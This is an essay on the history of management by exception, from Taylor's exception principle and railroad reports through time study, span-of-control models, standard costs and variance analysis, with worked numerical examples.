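# Taylor's exception principle and the history of management by exception

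## What management by exception is and what it assumes

Management by exception is the practice of bringing to a superior only the results that deviate from an agreed standard, and leaving the rest of the work to run without the superior's attention. A factory manager who receives a list of the late orders and nothing about the punctual ones manages by exception. So does a finance director who looks into a department's spending only when it strays from the budget. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor gave the idea its best-known early statement in *Shop Management* (1911), where he called it the "exception principle". In military logistics, the U.S. Army's *Management by Exception* describes managers setting operational boundaries, spending only enough effort to keep materiel inside them, and concentrating on the items that fall outside.

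### A workshop with 200 jobs a day

Imagine a machine shop that finishes 200 jobs a day. The shop has a standard time for each job, and the superior sees only the jobs that miss their standard by more than 10%. Four of the day's jobs might look like this:

| Job | Standard time | Actual time | Deviation | Does the superior see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill a plate | 40 min | 43 min | +7.5% | No |
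| Turn a shaft | 60 min | 75 min | +25% | Yes |
| Cut a keyway | 20 min | 17 min | −15% | Yes |
| Grind a blade | 50 min | 52 min | +4% | No |

The arrangement has six parts, in sequence. The first is a standard, meaning the time, cost, quality or quantity that the shop expects of the work; here it is a number of minutes. The second is measurement, in which a clerk or the worker notes how long the job took. The third is comparison of the actual time with the standard, which gives the deviation. The fourth is the threshold, the size of deviation at which a matter goes to a superior, and this shop has set it at 10%. The fifth is an exception report to the superior, listing only the items beyond the threshold. The sixth is the response, in which the superior may have a lathe repaired, train a worker, correct the standard, or look into the job and decide that it needs no action.

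The keyway is on the list although the worker beat the standard. Kenkel, writing for managers of cooperatives in *The Forgotten Branch of Management by Exception*, says many managers think of the practice only as a guide to corrective action. He counts as exceptions both problems, where results fall below the standard, and opportunities, where they rise above it. A keyway cut in 17 minutes could mean that the worker found a better method, that he skipped a step, or that the standard was too generous from the start. The report shows the superior where to look but not which explanation is correct.

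Suppose that twelve of the 200 jobs cross the threshold on a given day. The other 188 make up the routine flow, which the superior does not see. The system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a reported deviation that has no cause worth acting on, such as a shaft that took 75 minutes because of a fire drill. A missed exception is a real problem that never reaches the superior. For example, the plate in the table may be cracked, but the shop checks only how long the job took, so the plate stays in the routine flow.

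### Attention as the scarce resource

The case for management by exception starts from the length of the working day. A superior who gave five minutes to each of the 200 jobs would need 16 hours and 40 minutes. Giving twenty minutes to each of twelve jobs would take four hours and allow four times as much time for each.

The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave this reasoning a general form. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), he argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He concluded that a management information system should aim to reduce the time a manager spends receiving information, rather than to bring him everything he needs (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015).

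Most of the burden of information therefore falls on the reader. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever world events became busy. The ministry bought line printers with much greater capacity. Apparently nobody asked whether the people who read the dispatches, including the Foreign Minister, could cope with the larger volume.

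Simon also offered a test that applies to exception reports. A new computer or office relieves the rest of an organization only if it absorbs more of the information that others used to receive than it produces. He called a unit that passes this test an "information condenser" (quoted in *Information and Attention*, a practitioner's essay on the talk), and he wanted designers to begin by asking how much information the unit could keep from other people's attention. The workshop's report takes in 200 results and passes on twelve. If the superior still reads the full list, the report fails the test because it adds to the superior's reading.

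A second argument for management by exception is that managers may overreact to unusual events. The economist Moritz Mosenhauer models such a manager and finds that a firm may do better to control what the manager receives, even withholding valuable signals that take no resources to send or read. If reading becomes easier, Simon's reason for filtering weakens because it depends on superiors being busy, while Mosenhauer's is unaffected because it depends on the manager's temperament. The model also directly links the manager's overreaction to a disadvantage, a more rigid organization.

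### How many subordinates one superior can have

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano modeled the saving of attention mathematically. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) credits him with starting the economic literature on knowledge hierarchies, organizations in which people at lower levels solve the routine problems and refer the rarer and harder ones upward. The reasoning is that knowledge takes effort to acquire, so it is more efficient to teach many workers the common problems and a few specialists the uncommon ones.

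The span of control, the number of subordinates under one superior, follows in a few steps. Let each subordinate meet one problem per day and solve a share q of them. The remaining share, 1 − q, goes to the superior, who spends h days on each. With n subordinates, n(1 − q) problems arrive each day and take up n × h(1 − q) days of the superior's time. The superior has one day to give, so the limit is

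n × h(1 − q) = 1, and therefore n = 1/(h(1 − q)).

Suppose h is 0.1, which is 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. One superior can then serve 50 subordinates if they solve 80% of their problems, or 200 if they solve 95%.

| Share that subordinates solve (q) | Span of control | Problems reaching the superior per day | Share of all problems the superior sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
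| 0.80 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The third column is constant because a fully occupied superior handles 1/h problems a day, here ten, whatever the size of the group. Better subordinates let the superior oversee a larger group, but those ten problems are then a smaller share of its work. The span can grow without reducing the share the superior sees only if h falls. Halving h to 0.05 doubles the span at every level of q and leaves that share unchanged. Later models have added AI to hierarchies of this kind. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), the best span first narrows and then widens as automation spreads among the workers, provided that a hierarchy remains.

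Garicano's subordinates have to notice a difficulty and ask for help, whereas in the workshop a measurement brings the job to the superior's notice whether or not the machinist thinks anything is wrong. Most real organizations use both methods.

### Assumptions behind the arithmetic

The formula gives the right span of control only under conditions it does not include. The five most important are that the standard is right, performance is measured honestly, subordinates recognize and refer problems they cannot solve, the threshold separates real problems from random variation, and the superior still understands the work.

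A wrong standard makes every comparison against it misleading. Suppose a job needs 50 minutes but the shop's standard is 60. With a 10% threshold, any time from 54 to 66 minutes goes unreported. A worker who takes 65 minutes, 30% longer than the job needs, is not reported, while one who does the job properly in 50 is reported as an exception. If the standard is instead 40 minutes, a properly done job runs 25% over every time, and the superior's list fills up with jobs that have nothing wrong with them.

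Honest measurement is hard to guarantee because the person who does the work often supplies the figure. For example, two jobs with a standard of 40 minutes each might actually take 46 and 37 minutes. The first should be reported as an exception. But if the worker records 43 and 40 instead, the total is still 83 minutes, neither job is reported, and nobody could detect the change from the figures.

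Subordinates must also know the limits of their own competence and be willing to admit them. *Information and Attention* states that leaders can leave most operational problems alone if the people close to the work can solve them and know which conditions call for help. The formula can go badly wrong here because a superior can normally observe only the problems that subordinates report. Suppose that 200 subordinates solve 90% of their problems and keep quiet about half of the rest. Ten problems a day reach the superior, the same number that a group with q = 0.95 would send, so the span of 200 looks right. Another ten a day are neither solved nor reported. If those subordinates began to report everything, the superior would face twenty problems, or two days of work, each day and would probably conclude that the group had become worse.

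Workers in Garicano's basic model have no reason to hide anything, so the model doesn't address why someone might keep quiet. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* takes up that question. In its model, tasks differ in how effectively others can monitor them, and people at higher levels influence the pay of those below through what they report, so the design of the hierarchy depends on who can credibly monitor whom. This is closer to an ordinary workplace, where a request for help can also count as evidence against the person who makes it.

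The threshold must also be wide enough to allow for normal variation, because job times vary even when nothing is wrong. If the times of sound jobs follow a bell curve around the standard, with a standard deviation of 5%, about nine of the 200 jobs will cross a 10% threshold every day by chance. With a standard deviation of 10%, about 63 will, and the superior is again overloaded. False alarms take up the superior's time just as real problems do. If one sound job in twenty is also referred upward, a superior whose subordinates solve 95% of their problems can serve 100 subordinates instead of 200.

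For a long time, writers on the subject paid little attention to this. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that the literature hardly ever explained what an exception was, and that nobody could manage by exception without a definition. He defined one as "a significant change with an identifiable cause". The change has to be large compared with the usual scatter, and it has to have a cause that a person could find. By that definition the nine chance jobs are not exceptions, though a 10% rule flags every one of them.

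Penno (2022), in *A Positive Theory of Accounting-Based Management by Exception*, judges simple thresholds more favourably. He treats a threshold as a short message from the planning stage, when the organization has time to think, to the control stage, when the manager does not. In his model, a fixed threshold performs almost as well as telling the manager everything. He also finds that less important activities may need tighter thresholds than important ones, contrary to the accountant's habit of judging an item by its size. These results are theoretical. They concern what a well-chosen threshold can do and are not evidence that organizations choose thresholds well.

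The remaining assumption is that h is constant, so that a superior can sort out a referred problem in 48 minutes however little of the ordinary work they have seen lately. If losing touch with that work raises h from 0.1 to 0.2, the span at q = 0.95 drops from 200 to 100, and a superior who already has 200 subordinates falls another day behind every working day.

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who replied to Simon's 1971 talk, gave a reason to expect this. According to Caulfield's account of the reply, Deutsch described attention as a chain of operations in which a person recognizes roughly what deserves notice, tracks it, interprets it by asking what it resembles, chooses a response, carries it out, and learns from the result. Recognition and interpretation both draw on memory, so somebody who has seen few ordinary shafts will struggle to say what is odd about this one. Deutsch also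 thought that filters would need more than one path for information, so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate something relevant. This conflicts with Simon's view that a condenser works by withholding information. An exception report on its own is a single bottleneck, and adding the second path Deutsch wanted would use some of the attention that the report saves.

The assumptions tend to fail in one of three ways. Problems go unreported when subordinates do not recognize them, keep quiet about them, or enter false figures, and to their superiors this looks the same as good work. Superiors lose touch with routine work when they see too little of it to judge a standard or make sense of the exceptions that reach them. Thresholds become distorted when they are set too wide or too tight for the normal variation in the work, or when the people being measured bargain over the standard and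 shift their figures to stay within the limits.

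## 1880s to 1911: Taylor's exception principle and the planning department

### Railroad reports before Taylor

Railroads needed something like management by exception before factories did, because a superintendent could not see most of his trains. Daniel McCallum, general superintendent of the New York and Erie Railroad in the 1850s, received hourly telegraph reports on the position of every passenger train and the principal freight trains. According to his description, which Quotewise reproduces, a conductor had to explain the delay to the station operator if a passenger train arrived more than ten minutes late or a freight train more than half an hour late. The operator then telegraphed the cause to McCallum. McCallum's office entered the reports in a table that showed the progress of trains on every division.

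Here the timetable was the standard, with a separate threshold for each of two kinds of traffic. But McCallum also saw the positions of the punctual trains, and when a train crossed its threshold, somebody only had to explain why. Nobody had to explain a train that ran early. The organization was already large enough for McCallum to chart the number and class of employees in each department, using the returns of September 1855, in *New York and Erie Railroad diagram representing a plan of organization*.

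Taylor adapted railroad-style accounts for the companies that hired him as a consultant. In *Shop Management* he wanted manufacturers to close their books every month, about as completely as most firms did once a year, and to enter the cost of each article on a comparative sheet. In the next period, accountants built variance analysis on such comparisons.

### The paper of 1903 and the book of 1911

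The exception principle dates from 1903, although many readers know it from the 1911 book. Taylor presented "Shop Management" as paper No. 1003 at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' Saratoga meeting in June 1903. The principle takes up one paragraph, number 288 of 464. When Harper & Brothers reissued the paper as a book in 1911, Taylor changed only the punctuation and capitalization of that paragraph.

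In his other book of 1911, *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor only lists the exception principle among the mechanisms of his system, along with slide rules and instruction cards, and warns that hundreds of people had mistaken these mechanisms for its essence. By then he had a much larger audience. Hardly anyone had called his methods "scientific management" before November 1910, when the lawyer Louis Brandeis made the phrase famous.

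Taylor did not claim to have invented the principle. He wrote that it was coming into use in isolated cases, mostly among people who did not see it as a principle that should apply to all of management.

### What paragraph 288 asks for

Taylor described the manager of a large business, swamped at his desk by letters and reports, who thought he should initial or stamp each one. The manager felt that this kept him in close touch with the entire business. Taylor thought it a sad sight and proposed the reverse in his exception principle.

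Under the exception principle, the manager receives only condensed reports, which must be "invariably comparative" and cover every element of the management. For example, a report of 900 castings this month means little until the manager sees that the usual figure is 1,200. An assistant first goes over the reports carefully and points out the exceptions, "both the especially good and especially bad". The manager can then see in a few minutes whether the business is progressing, and has time left for broader policy and for studying the character and fitness of the important men under him.

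Taylor's assistant marks the exceptions in a short summary of the whole business, and the manager receives the full summary, whereas the superior in the workshop example sees only the exceptions. If the assistant overlooked something, Taylor's manager might still find it in the summary. Taylor's paragraph sets no numerical threshold, so the assistant must judge what is especially good or bad. Some companies now give that job to software that reviews the work of AI agents.

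The assistant could compare results with past averages or with standards, and in Taylor's shops the two could be far apart. Workers often held their output down, which Taylor called "soldiering", so that employers would not learn how fast the work could go. When Taylor was a machinist, the other men ordered him to slow to half speed or be thrown over the fence. The past average in such a shop is the pace the men have agreed on, so a manager who compares this month with last month will find nothing unusual. The principle therefore needed a standard that did not come from past output.

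Taylor also applied the term to disputes. If two foremen with different duties could not settle a difficulty, they sent for their own superiors. If the superiors also disagreed, the case went to the assistant superintendent, whose rulings gradually became the unwritten law of the shop. This kind of exception depends on people being willing to refer a problem upward rather than on figures. Taylor promised further illustrations but never used the term again in the book, though some of his other devices fit it well. An inspector signed a daily card stating that a worker had done his task satisfactorily "except the following items", and a clerk notified the purchasing agent whenever a stock of material fell below a set figure.

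### How time study produced a standard

As foreman of the machine shop at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia, Taylor had set prices by searching the records of old jobs and guessing. In 1883 he began to time the elements of each job with a stopwatch and add up the times.

His worked example is digging earth and moving it by wheelbarrow. Let a be the time to fill the barrow, b to prepare to wheel it, c to wheel it 100 feet full, d to dump it and turn, e to return 100 feet empty, and f to drop the barrow and start shoveling again. Let p be the time to loosen one cubic yard with a pick, and L the load of the barrow in cubic feet. A cubic yard is 27 cubic feet, which makes 27/L loads. Over a distance of D feet, the working time per cubic yard is therefore

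p + (27/L) × [a + b + d + f + (D/100)(c + e)].

With this method, a clerk could set a standard for a job that nobody in the shop had done before. Taylor thought fifty or sixty small elements would be enough to determine the times for many thousands of shoveling jobs.

Some elements were too short to time individually. Loading pig iron has four: picking up the pig, walking with it, placing it on the car, and walking back. An observer can time them in four overlapping sets of three. The four totals count every element three times, so a third of their sum is the time of the whole cycle. Subtracting a set's time from the cycle time gives the time of the element left out of that set. Timing the elements in pairs does not work, because the four resulting equations are not independent. Taylor's colleague Carl Barth found the general rule that the number of elements in a set must share no factor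 with the number in the cycle.

The arithmetic was sound, but several of its inputs depended on judgment. One was the allowance for rest and unavoidable delays, about 27% of the total time in the wheelbarrow example. If the elements of a job add up to 40 minutes, an allowance of 27% gives a standard of about 55 minutes, and one of 20% gives 50. Taylor believed that an observer could measure the allowance about as accurately as anything else.

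The choice of worker made a much bigger difference. Taylor preferred to time "first-class" men working at their best, and he claimed that such men could usually do two to four times as much as the average. Deciding where in that range to set the task was, he said, one of the most difficult parts of the work. He nearly always chose a task that took a first-class man's best effort, and offered a large premium for it. But he also advised adjusting the task to the local supply of labor, with the highest standard in a city like Philadelphia and perhaps a lower one in a small country town. The same time on the same job could therefore meet the standard in one place and fall short in another, so this part of the standard was a management decision that could not be settled by timing alone.

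One of Taylor's sample instruction cards gives two times for the same job, a "proper time" of 65 minutes and a limit of 108 minutes for earning the bonus on the first attempt. A worker who took 100 minutes would earn the bonus despite running 54% over the proper time, so whether he counted as an exception would depend on which time the clerk used.

Workers did not always know that someone was timing them. Sanford Thompson, an engineer who spent six years timing the building trades, designed a case that looked like a pocket notebook, with stopwatches hidden in the cover. Taylor wrote that he disliked spying and that it was generally best to time people openly, but he accepted the hidden watch when telling the worker would only cause a row.

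### The planning department and its returns

Taylor wanted to move planning and clerical work out of the shop and into a planning department. The department wrote an instruction card for each operation, listing the tools, the depth of each cut, the speed and feed of the machine, the time allowed and the rate of pay. Instead of a single foreman, each worker had eight "functional" bosses. Four worked in the shop and oversaw setup, cutting speed, quality, and the care of the machines. The other four worked from the planning room and handled routing, instruction cards, time and cost records, and discipline.

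Each worker filled in a card when he finished a job, and again at quitting time, and sent it to the planning room. There it passed through the routing, balance and cost clerks before reaching the pay sheet. The clerks used these cards to lay out the next day's work. Taylor thought that, at least in theory, a works could run smoothly under this system for a month without the manager, the superintendent or their assistants.

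One member of the department kept a timetable of when every report was due and had to keep bothering anyone who was late. This was an important safeguard, because when managers take silence as a sign that all is well, a missing report looks the same as an empty one.

All of this took a great deal of clerical labor, so the exception principle saved the attention of top managers by giving more work to people lower down. Taylor defended this arrangement by comparing four companies in the same line of work. The three that were large and successful had one "non-producer", a category that included clerks, foremen and managers, for every six or seven producers. The fourth, which was notoriously badly managed, had one for every eleven. Four companies are too few to show that the clerks caused the success, but the comparison shows how large an office Taylor was prepared to pay for.

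Taylor did not expect the paperwork to replace contact with the workers. He wrote that an employer who walked through his works wearing kid gloves, and who talked down to the men or did not talk to them at all, had no chance of learning what they really thought. He believed men would rather have their bosses blame them than pass them by day after day without a word.

### Pay as a check on reporting

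Taylor used pay to get workers to fill in their cards correctly. Each man recorded his own time or piece-work pay on the same card as the other information the planning room wanted, and the clerks did not enter his pay until the card was correct. An incomplete card went back to him. Taylor proposed the same for inspectors, gang bosses and clerks, whose reports could carry a pay coupon that the office would detach only after finding the report correct.

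The rule gave people a strong reason to report fully and on time, but it was much less effective against plausible false entries. The planning department also recorded when men arrived and left, as a check against error and cheating. These records could not show whether a worker had shifted minutes between jobs, as in the earlier workshop example, and a bonus on the slow job gave him a reason to do so.

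Bonuses also drew attention to shortfalls. Under ordinary piece work, Taylor wrote, output could fall a long way before either the men or the management particularly noticed. With a daily task, a worker who fell short lost that day's bonus, so both he and the management knew at once. In his colleague Henry Gantt's version, the worker kept his ordinary day's pay but lost the same bonus whether he was one piece short or a dozen, so the loss didn't show how far short he had fallen.

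Taylor also saw people take advantage of a threshold. Some shops gave out "bad marks" and punished a man only when he had collected more than a certain number in a week or month, so some men deliberately took close to the maximum. Taylor preferred fines that started with small offenses and rose with seriousness, which left no free allowance to use up. His own ranged from one cent to sixty dollars, and he insisted that every cent go back to the men, usually through an accident insurance fund. He did not apply this reasoning to the daily task, where a fixed limit still separated success from failure.

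### How much of it existed, and who objected

The complete system was rare, by Taylor's own account. He introduced five of the functional roles at Midvale in 1882 and 1883 but did not dare recommend the idea to his superiors until years later. As master mechanic there, he used standards and written reminders to cut the repair force to a third of its size before the works had a planning department. The machine shop at Bethlehem Steel, more than a quarter of a mile long, did run from a single planning room. Yet Taylor told the engineers in 1903 that no single establishment showed a large part of the best details of management, and he repeated the sentence almost word for word in 1911.

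He also warned that a large works would need two to four years to change over, and that about two out of three men who trained as functional foremen would leave or prove unsatisfactory. His evidence of success came mostly from his own jobs, such as a boiler overhaul that cost $11 with an instruction card, compared with an average of $62 without one. He was promoting his own system, and he gave no records that would let an outsider check these figures. The figures also do not show the effect of the exception principle alone, because he changed tools, methods, supervision and pay together.

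The engineers who discussed the paper in 1903 argued mostly about pay and unions. Henry Towne called it the most valuable contribution to the subject so far, and Harrington Emerson was even more enthusiastic. F. A. Halsey, who had a rival bonus plan, raised the most relevant objections, though neither he nor Taylor, in his reply, mentioned the exception principle. Halsey thought few shops could afford so much organization. He also complained that Taylor's plan moved the use of intelligence from the worker to somebody else, whereas his own plan paid workers for using their wits. Taylor replied that his system worked because management had complete control of the speed of work, and that dividing this control had caused most of the quarreling under older systems.

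Halsey's complaint still matters for the exception principle, because the person at the machine is often the first to see that a standard is wrong. Taylor required a gang boss to carry out the planning room's instructions promptly, even if he was convinced that he knew a much better way, and to seek changes only afterwards. In the meantime his returns would show a job done according to the card, so the clerks would have no exception to mark.

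## 1900s to 1930s: standard costs and the analysis of variances

Taylor's planning department could set the minutes that a job should take, but minutes of labor cannot be added to pounds of steel, so accountants and engineers expressed the standards in money. A standard cost is the quantity of labor or material that a job should need, multiplied by a standard price. If a job should take 40 minutes and the standard wage is 60 cents an hour, its standard labor cost is 40 cents. Accountants call the difference between the actual cost and the standard cost a variance, which is unrelated to the statistical measure of spread. Once every deviation was in dollars, a superior could compare departments that did different work.

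### Emerson's standard cost and avoidable loss

Whitmore (1984) collects six articles on standard costing and cost accounting that the accountant John Whitmore wrote between 1906 and 1908. Harrington Emerson, the engineer who had warmly praised Taylor's paper in 1903, began a series of magazine articles in July 1908. In the revised book version, *Efficiency as a Basis for Operation and Wages*, Emerson (1914) wanted companies to work out costs before a job began and to divide every expense into a standard cost and an avoidable loss.

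He gave the example of a railroad that spends $3 million a year repairing locomotives that run 30 million miles, or 10 cents a mile. An efficiency engineer tests samples of the work and judges that the shops reach 60% of what they could achieve. The standard then becomes 6 cents a mile, and the auditor enters the other 4 cents as preventable waste. The president only has to watch whether the 60% rises.

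Emerson argued that a cost figure alone could badly mislead a superior. The vice-president of one railroad was inclined to order a type of locomotive that cost 10 cents a mile to repair in the east over a similar type that cost 14 cents in the west. According to Emerson, the western shops were 50% efficient and the eastern shops 80%, so the true costs were 7 cents and 8 cents and the western type was cheaper. The conclusion depends heavily on the efficiency figures, which came from an engineer's judgment. If the western shops had been 60% efficient, the true cost of the western type would have been 8.4 cents, and the eastern type would have been cheaper.

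In one department of a large works, Emerson compared an actual cost of $104.85 an hour, averaged over twelve months, with a standard of $68.05. He thought the president needed to see little more than this comparison each month. He also expected new standards of perhaps $60 by the time the department reached $68.05. A standard that is always below the actual cost may be a good target, but it's a poor basis for management by exception because the department is always an exception. The president would learn more from how the gap changed than from its size.

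Emerson also criticized how the older system used exceptions, because it compared each month's costs with the previous month's. He described a clerk who had learned "the method of exceptions" and approved every job whose cost had hardly changed. A job done by labor at 60% efficiency under perfect conditions could cost the same as one done by perfect labor under 60% conditions. Emerson calculated that both were 25% too expensive, but the clerk would approve both.

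The same clerk might notice that surfacing a slide valve cost $37.00 in one month and $3.65 in another, but by then the work was six weeks old. The foreman could reply that the right machine had been busy, that the highly paid man who did it had nothing else to do, or that it was an emergency job and the customer had to pay anyway. The investigation saved no money, and the clerk soon lost interest in his duties.

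### Harrison's one-page report

G. Charter Harrison, a chartered accountant, thought that engineers such as Emerson understood the problem but not the accounting. He published articles in the magazine *Industrial Management* between October 1918 and March 1920 and turned them into a book, *Cost Accounting to Aid Production* (Harrison, 1921). In it he applied the "principle of exceptions" to cost reports. He said this required comparing all expenses with standards and then analyzing the differences by cause.

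An executive would receive one sheet with no more than fifty figures. It showed the month's total actual cost, the total standard cost, and the difference between them, which was divided among causes such as wage rates, the efficiency of operators, idle time and the price of supplies. Cost increases were in red ink. If the executive noticed an increase in salaries, he could check a detailed statement to find the departments and positions where it had occurred.

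Taylor had asked for especially good results as well as bad ones. Harrison quoted a popular author, George Horace Lorimer, who gave the same advice, but then defined the principle as concentration on the "abnormal and unfavorable condition". He also had less need of an assistant with good judgment, because he claimed his formulas were simple enough for any clerk who could read, write, add and subtract. But the sheet had no numerical threshold and showed small and large increases alike in red, so the executive still had to decide which ones to pursue.

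The formulas separate the effect of price from the effect of quantity. In modern terms, they are:

price variance = (actual price − standard price) × actual quantity

usage variance = (actual quantity − standard quantity) × standard price

A positive variance is unfavorable, because the company spent more than the standard, and a negative variance is favorable. The price and quantity variances add up to the difference between actual and standard cost, because the term "standard price × actual quantity" appears in both with opposite signs and cancels. The same formulas work for labor, with hours as the quantity and the hourly wage as the price.

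### Two large variances and a small total

Suppose a product should use 2 kg of material per unit, at a standard price of $5 per kilogram, and a factory makes 1,000 units.

| | Quantity | Price per kg | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for 1,000 units | 2,000 kg | $5.00 | $10,000 |
| Actual | 2,200 kg | $4.60 | $10,120 |

The price variance is ($4.60 − $5.00) × 2,200 = −$880, which is favorable. The usage variance is (2,200 − 2,000) × $5.00 = $1,000, which is unfavorable. The net variance is $120 unfavorable, or 1.2% of the standard cost.

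If a factory pays 8% less than the standard price for a material but uses 10% too much of it, the total cost is only 1.2% above standard. A company that reports a material to the superior only when its total cost is more than 5% from standard would miss this exception, and the waste could continue for months if the price stays low. Applying the 5% threshold to each variance separately would catch both, at 8.8% and 10% of the standard cost, but it would double the number of figures to check and produce more false alarms.

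The two variances may also have a common cause. Perhaps the purchasing agent bought cheap material that broke more often in the machines. He would then appear to have saved $880, and the foreman would appear to have wasted $1,000 because of the agent's decision. The agent would even get credit for the waste, since the price formula multiplies the saving of 40 cents per kg by all 2,200 kg, and $80 of his $880 comes from the 200 kg that the factory should not have used.

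Harrison complained that when factories looked only for increases in the cost of a part, they could overlook a serious new inefficiency because an old one had disappeared at the same time.

### The flexible budget

A standard cost for a month at full capacity is no use in a slack month. Harrison illustrated this with the pickling department of a steel mill, which uses acid to clean the metal. At full capacity the department processed 10 million pounds a month at a standard cost of $17,100. In his example month it processed 7.5 million pounds and spent $13,782. This was $3,318, or about 19%, below the original standard, but it should have spent less, because it had a quarter less metal to clean.

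A flexible budget restates the standard for the volume actually produced. Of the $17,100, Harrison treated $800 as fixed charges, for an exhaust fan, repairs, taxes and insurance, and the other $16,300 as costs that rise and fall with production. The budget for 7.5 million pounds is therefore

$800 + $16,300 × (7.5/10) = $13,025.

By this measure the department overspent by $757, or about 6%.

Harrison's own method was slightly different. He scaled down the whole $17,100, including the fixed charges, which gave a standard of $12,825 and an unfavorable variance of $957. He then separated out $200 as the cost of running below capacity, because the same fixed charges now covered fewer pounds of metal. His full analysis comes to this:

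| Cause | Effect on cost |
|---|---|
| Production below capacity | $200 unfavorable |
| Hours of labor | $195 favorable |
| Wage rates | $315 unfavorable |
| Quantity of materials | $230 favorable |
| Price of materials | $740 unfavorable |
| Quantity of steam and electricity | $55 unfavorable |
| Price of steam and electricity | $62 unfavorable |
| Taxes and insurance | $10 unfavorable |
| Total | $957 unfavorable |

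The department overspent mostly because of higher prices and wages, which its superintendent probably did not control. These added $1,117, while the shop saved a net $370 by using less labor and material than the standard allowed. The labor in the main process resembles the example of the 1,000 units above. It cost 4.7% more than standard, so a 5% threshold would not have flagged it, although the men's hourly rate was 8.3% above standard and they worked 3.3% fewer hours than standard.

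### Who answers for a variance

Variance analysis changed what a superior could reasonably ask of a subordinate. Under the older reports, Harrison wrote, the office would send for a foreman near the end of the month and tell him that his labor or tool cost per pound had risen the previous month. The foreman would try to remember an order that had given him trouble and blame it for the increase, and neither side could show whether he was right. One foreman improved a machine so that one man could do the work of two, and his superiors reprimanded him because the ratio of "non-productive" to "productive" labor in his department had gone up.

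Once the accounts separated price, quantity and idle capacity, a company could assign each variance to whoever controlled it. The purchasing agent would answer for the price of material and the foreman for its use. The cost of idle furnaces would not count against a steel superintendent whose company had too few orders. Harrison quoted the engineer Henry Gantt's complaint that accountants had designed cost systems for financiers who wanted to criticize the factory, and that the superintendent had no way to present his side. Harrison's system gave the superintendent figures he could use to do so.

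Harrison acknowledged that cost records could show how much of a cost increase came from higher wages, but not why wages had risen. If a usage variance is $1,000, somebody still has to go to the shop to find out whether the cause was bad material, a worn tool or a careless worker. A foreman who has to answer for a standard also has a reason to argue for an easy one, a problem that later research on budgets examined closely.

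Harrison also tried to solve a problem that Taylor's job cards left open, which was that a worker could move minutes from a slow job to a fast one. He proposed to stop recording the time on each repeated operation and compare only the day's totals. A man who worked ten hours and produced seven standard hours' worth of output was 70% efficient, and he gained nothing by shifting minutes between jobs. This also saved the clerks a great deal of work, since some operators had been changing jobs up to thirty times a day. But a daily total can still hide poor work, as a monthly one does on a larger scale, because a man who does one job very badly and the rest quickly can still reach 100%.

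Cost reports were also slow. Companies usually prepared complete cost statements once a month and issued them from five days to more than a month after the month ended. A fault that began on March 1 might not appear in a report until the end of April. Harrison thought an investigation was often of little value by then, and wanted daily reports on output, attendance and efficiency, and weekly reports on labor costs. He accepted that nobody could afford to produce the full statement daily.

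In *Accounting and the Construction of the Governable Person* (1987), Peter Miller and Ted O'Leary argued more critically that standard costing, along with scientific management and industrial psychology, made individuals accountable to a norm of efficiency. Standard costs turned each person's distance from the expected performance into a figure that superiors could compare, add up and act on, and budgets did the same for managers. Harrison's plan fits this interpretation well in one respect, since he wanted efficiency figures for each operator, daily if necessary.

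Emerson's figures suggest that controlling labor was only part of the purpose of standard costs. In one large plant, he found that direct labor made up 10% of total expenses, materials 50%, and overhead 40%. His formula for the cost of an operation had eighteen terms, and he wrote that a wage earner could affect only one of them, and that one very slightly.

Historians who study earlier industrial accounting have had a similar disagreement. In *Management accounting* (2020), Fleischman and McLean describe a project in which an economic rationalist, a Marxist and a follower of Michel Foucault studied the archive of the Carron Company, a business from the British Industrial Revolution. All three found its accounting impressive for the time, but they ended up publishing separate conclusions.

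### How much was new

Harrison, a consultant selling his own methods, called them an "absolute revolution" in the idea of what a cost system was for. But historians have found standards in use centuries earlier. Fleischman and McLean report that in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries the Royal Soap Factory of Seville had performance standards for raw materials and labor, and brought in outside experts to watch the tests on which they were based. Between 1717 and 1744, a royal textile mill in Guadalajara used standards to compare Spanish workers with imported Dutch ones. Managers of French companies were analyzing the causes of cost variations by the late 1830s.

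Some mid-twentieth-century historians, including David Solomons in 1952, thought British manufacturers did little management accounting during the Industrial Revolution. Later researchers found much more of it in company archives. Trevor Boyns and John Richard Edwards therefore describe the British history as one of continuity and change.

The strongest argument for the influence of scientific management is the change in how companies used standards. Fleischman and Tyson (1998), in *The Evolution of Standard Costing in the U.K. and U.S*, trace a shift from using them to make decisions to using them to control work. Early in the Industrial Revolution, a "standard" was usually a past actual cost that helped a manager set a price or choose whether to make a part or buy it. In the late nineteenth century, as mass production of uniform goods spread, companies began to judge work against norms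 set in advance. Seville's soap factory is a partial exception because its standards came from tests, but it used them mainly to calculate a "just price". Standards existed before engineers such as Taylor and Emerson, who made them more detailed and required subordinates to explain departures from them.

Ordinary companies adopted standard costing and variance analysis much more slowly than the literature suggests. Harrison (1930), in *Standard costs*, still gave instructions for installing such a system more than a decade after his first articles. Fleischman, Boyns and Tyson (2008), in *The Search for Standard Costing in the United States and Britain*, review the post-war literature in detail and conclude that it was only after the Second World War that these methods reached the level in practice that many historians had expected to find earlier.

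### "Relevance Lost" and the reports that remained

In *Relevance Lost* (1987), H. Thomas Johnson and Robert Kaplan argued that American companies had developed most of the useful techniques of management accounting by the mid-1920s and then let the subject stagnate. They blamed the growing influence of financial reporting to outsiders, which requires a total value for inventory on a fixed date but not a record of which department wasted material. By the 1980s, they wrote, managers were receiving information that was too late, too aggregated and too distorted to help them plan or control their work. Harrison had made the first two complaints nearly seventy years earlier about the systems he wanted standard costs to replace.

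Textbooks give the argument some support. According to a summary on the Management And Accounting Web, 73% of the material in cost accounting textbooks published between 1945 and 1950 dealt with inventory valuation and only 6% with management decisions. But in textbooks from 1960 to 1970 the shares were 46% and 33%, so teaching was becoming more useful to managers during part of the supposed decline. Textbook content is also weak evidence of what companies did.

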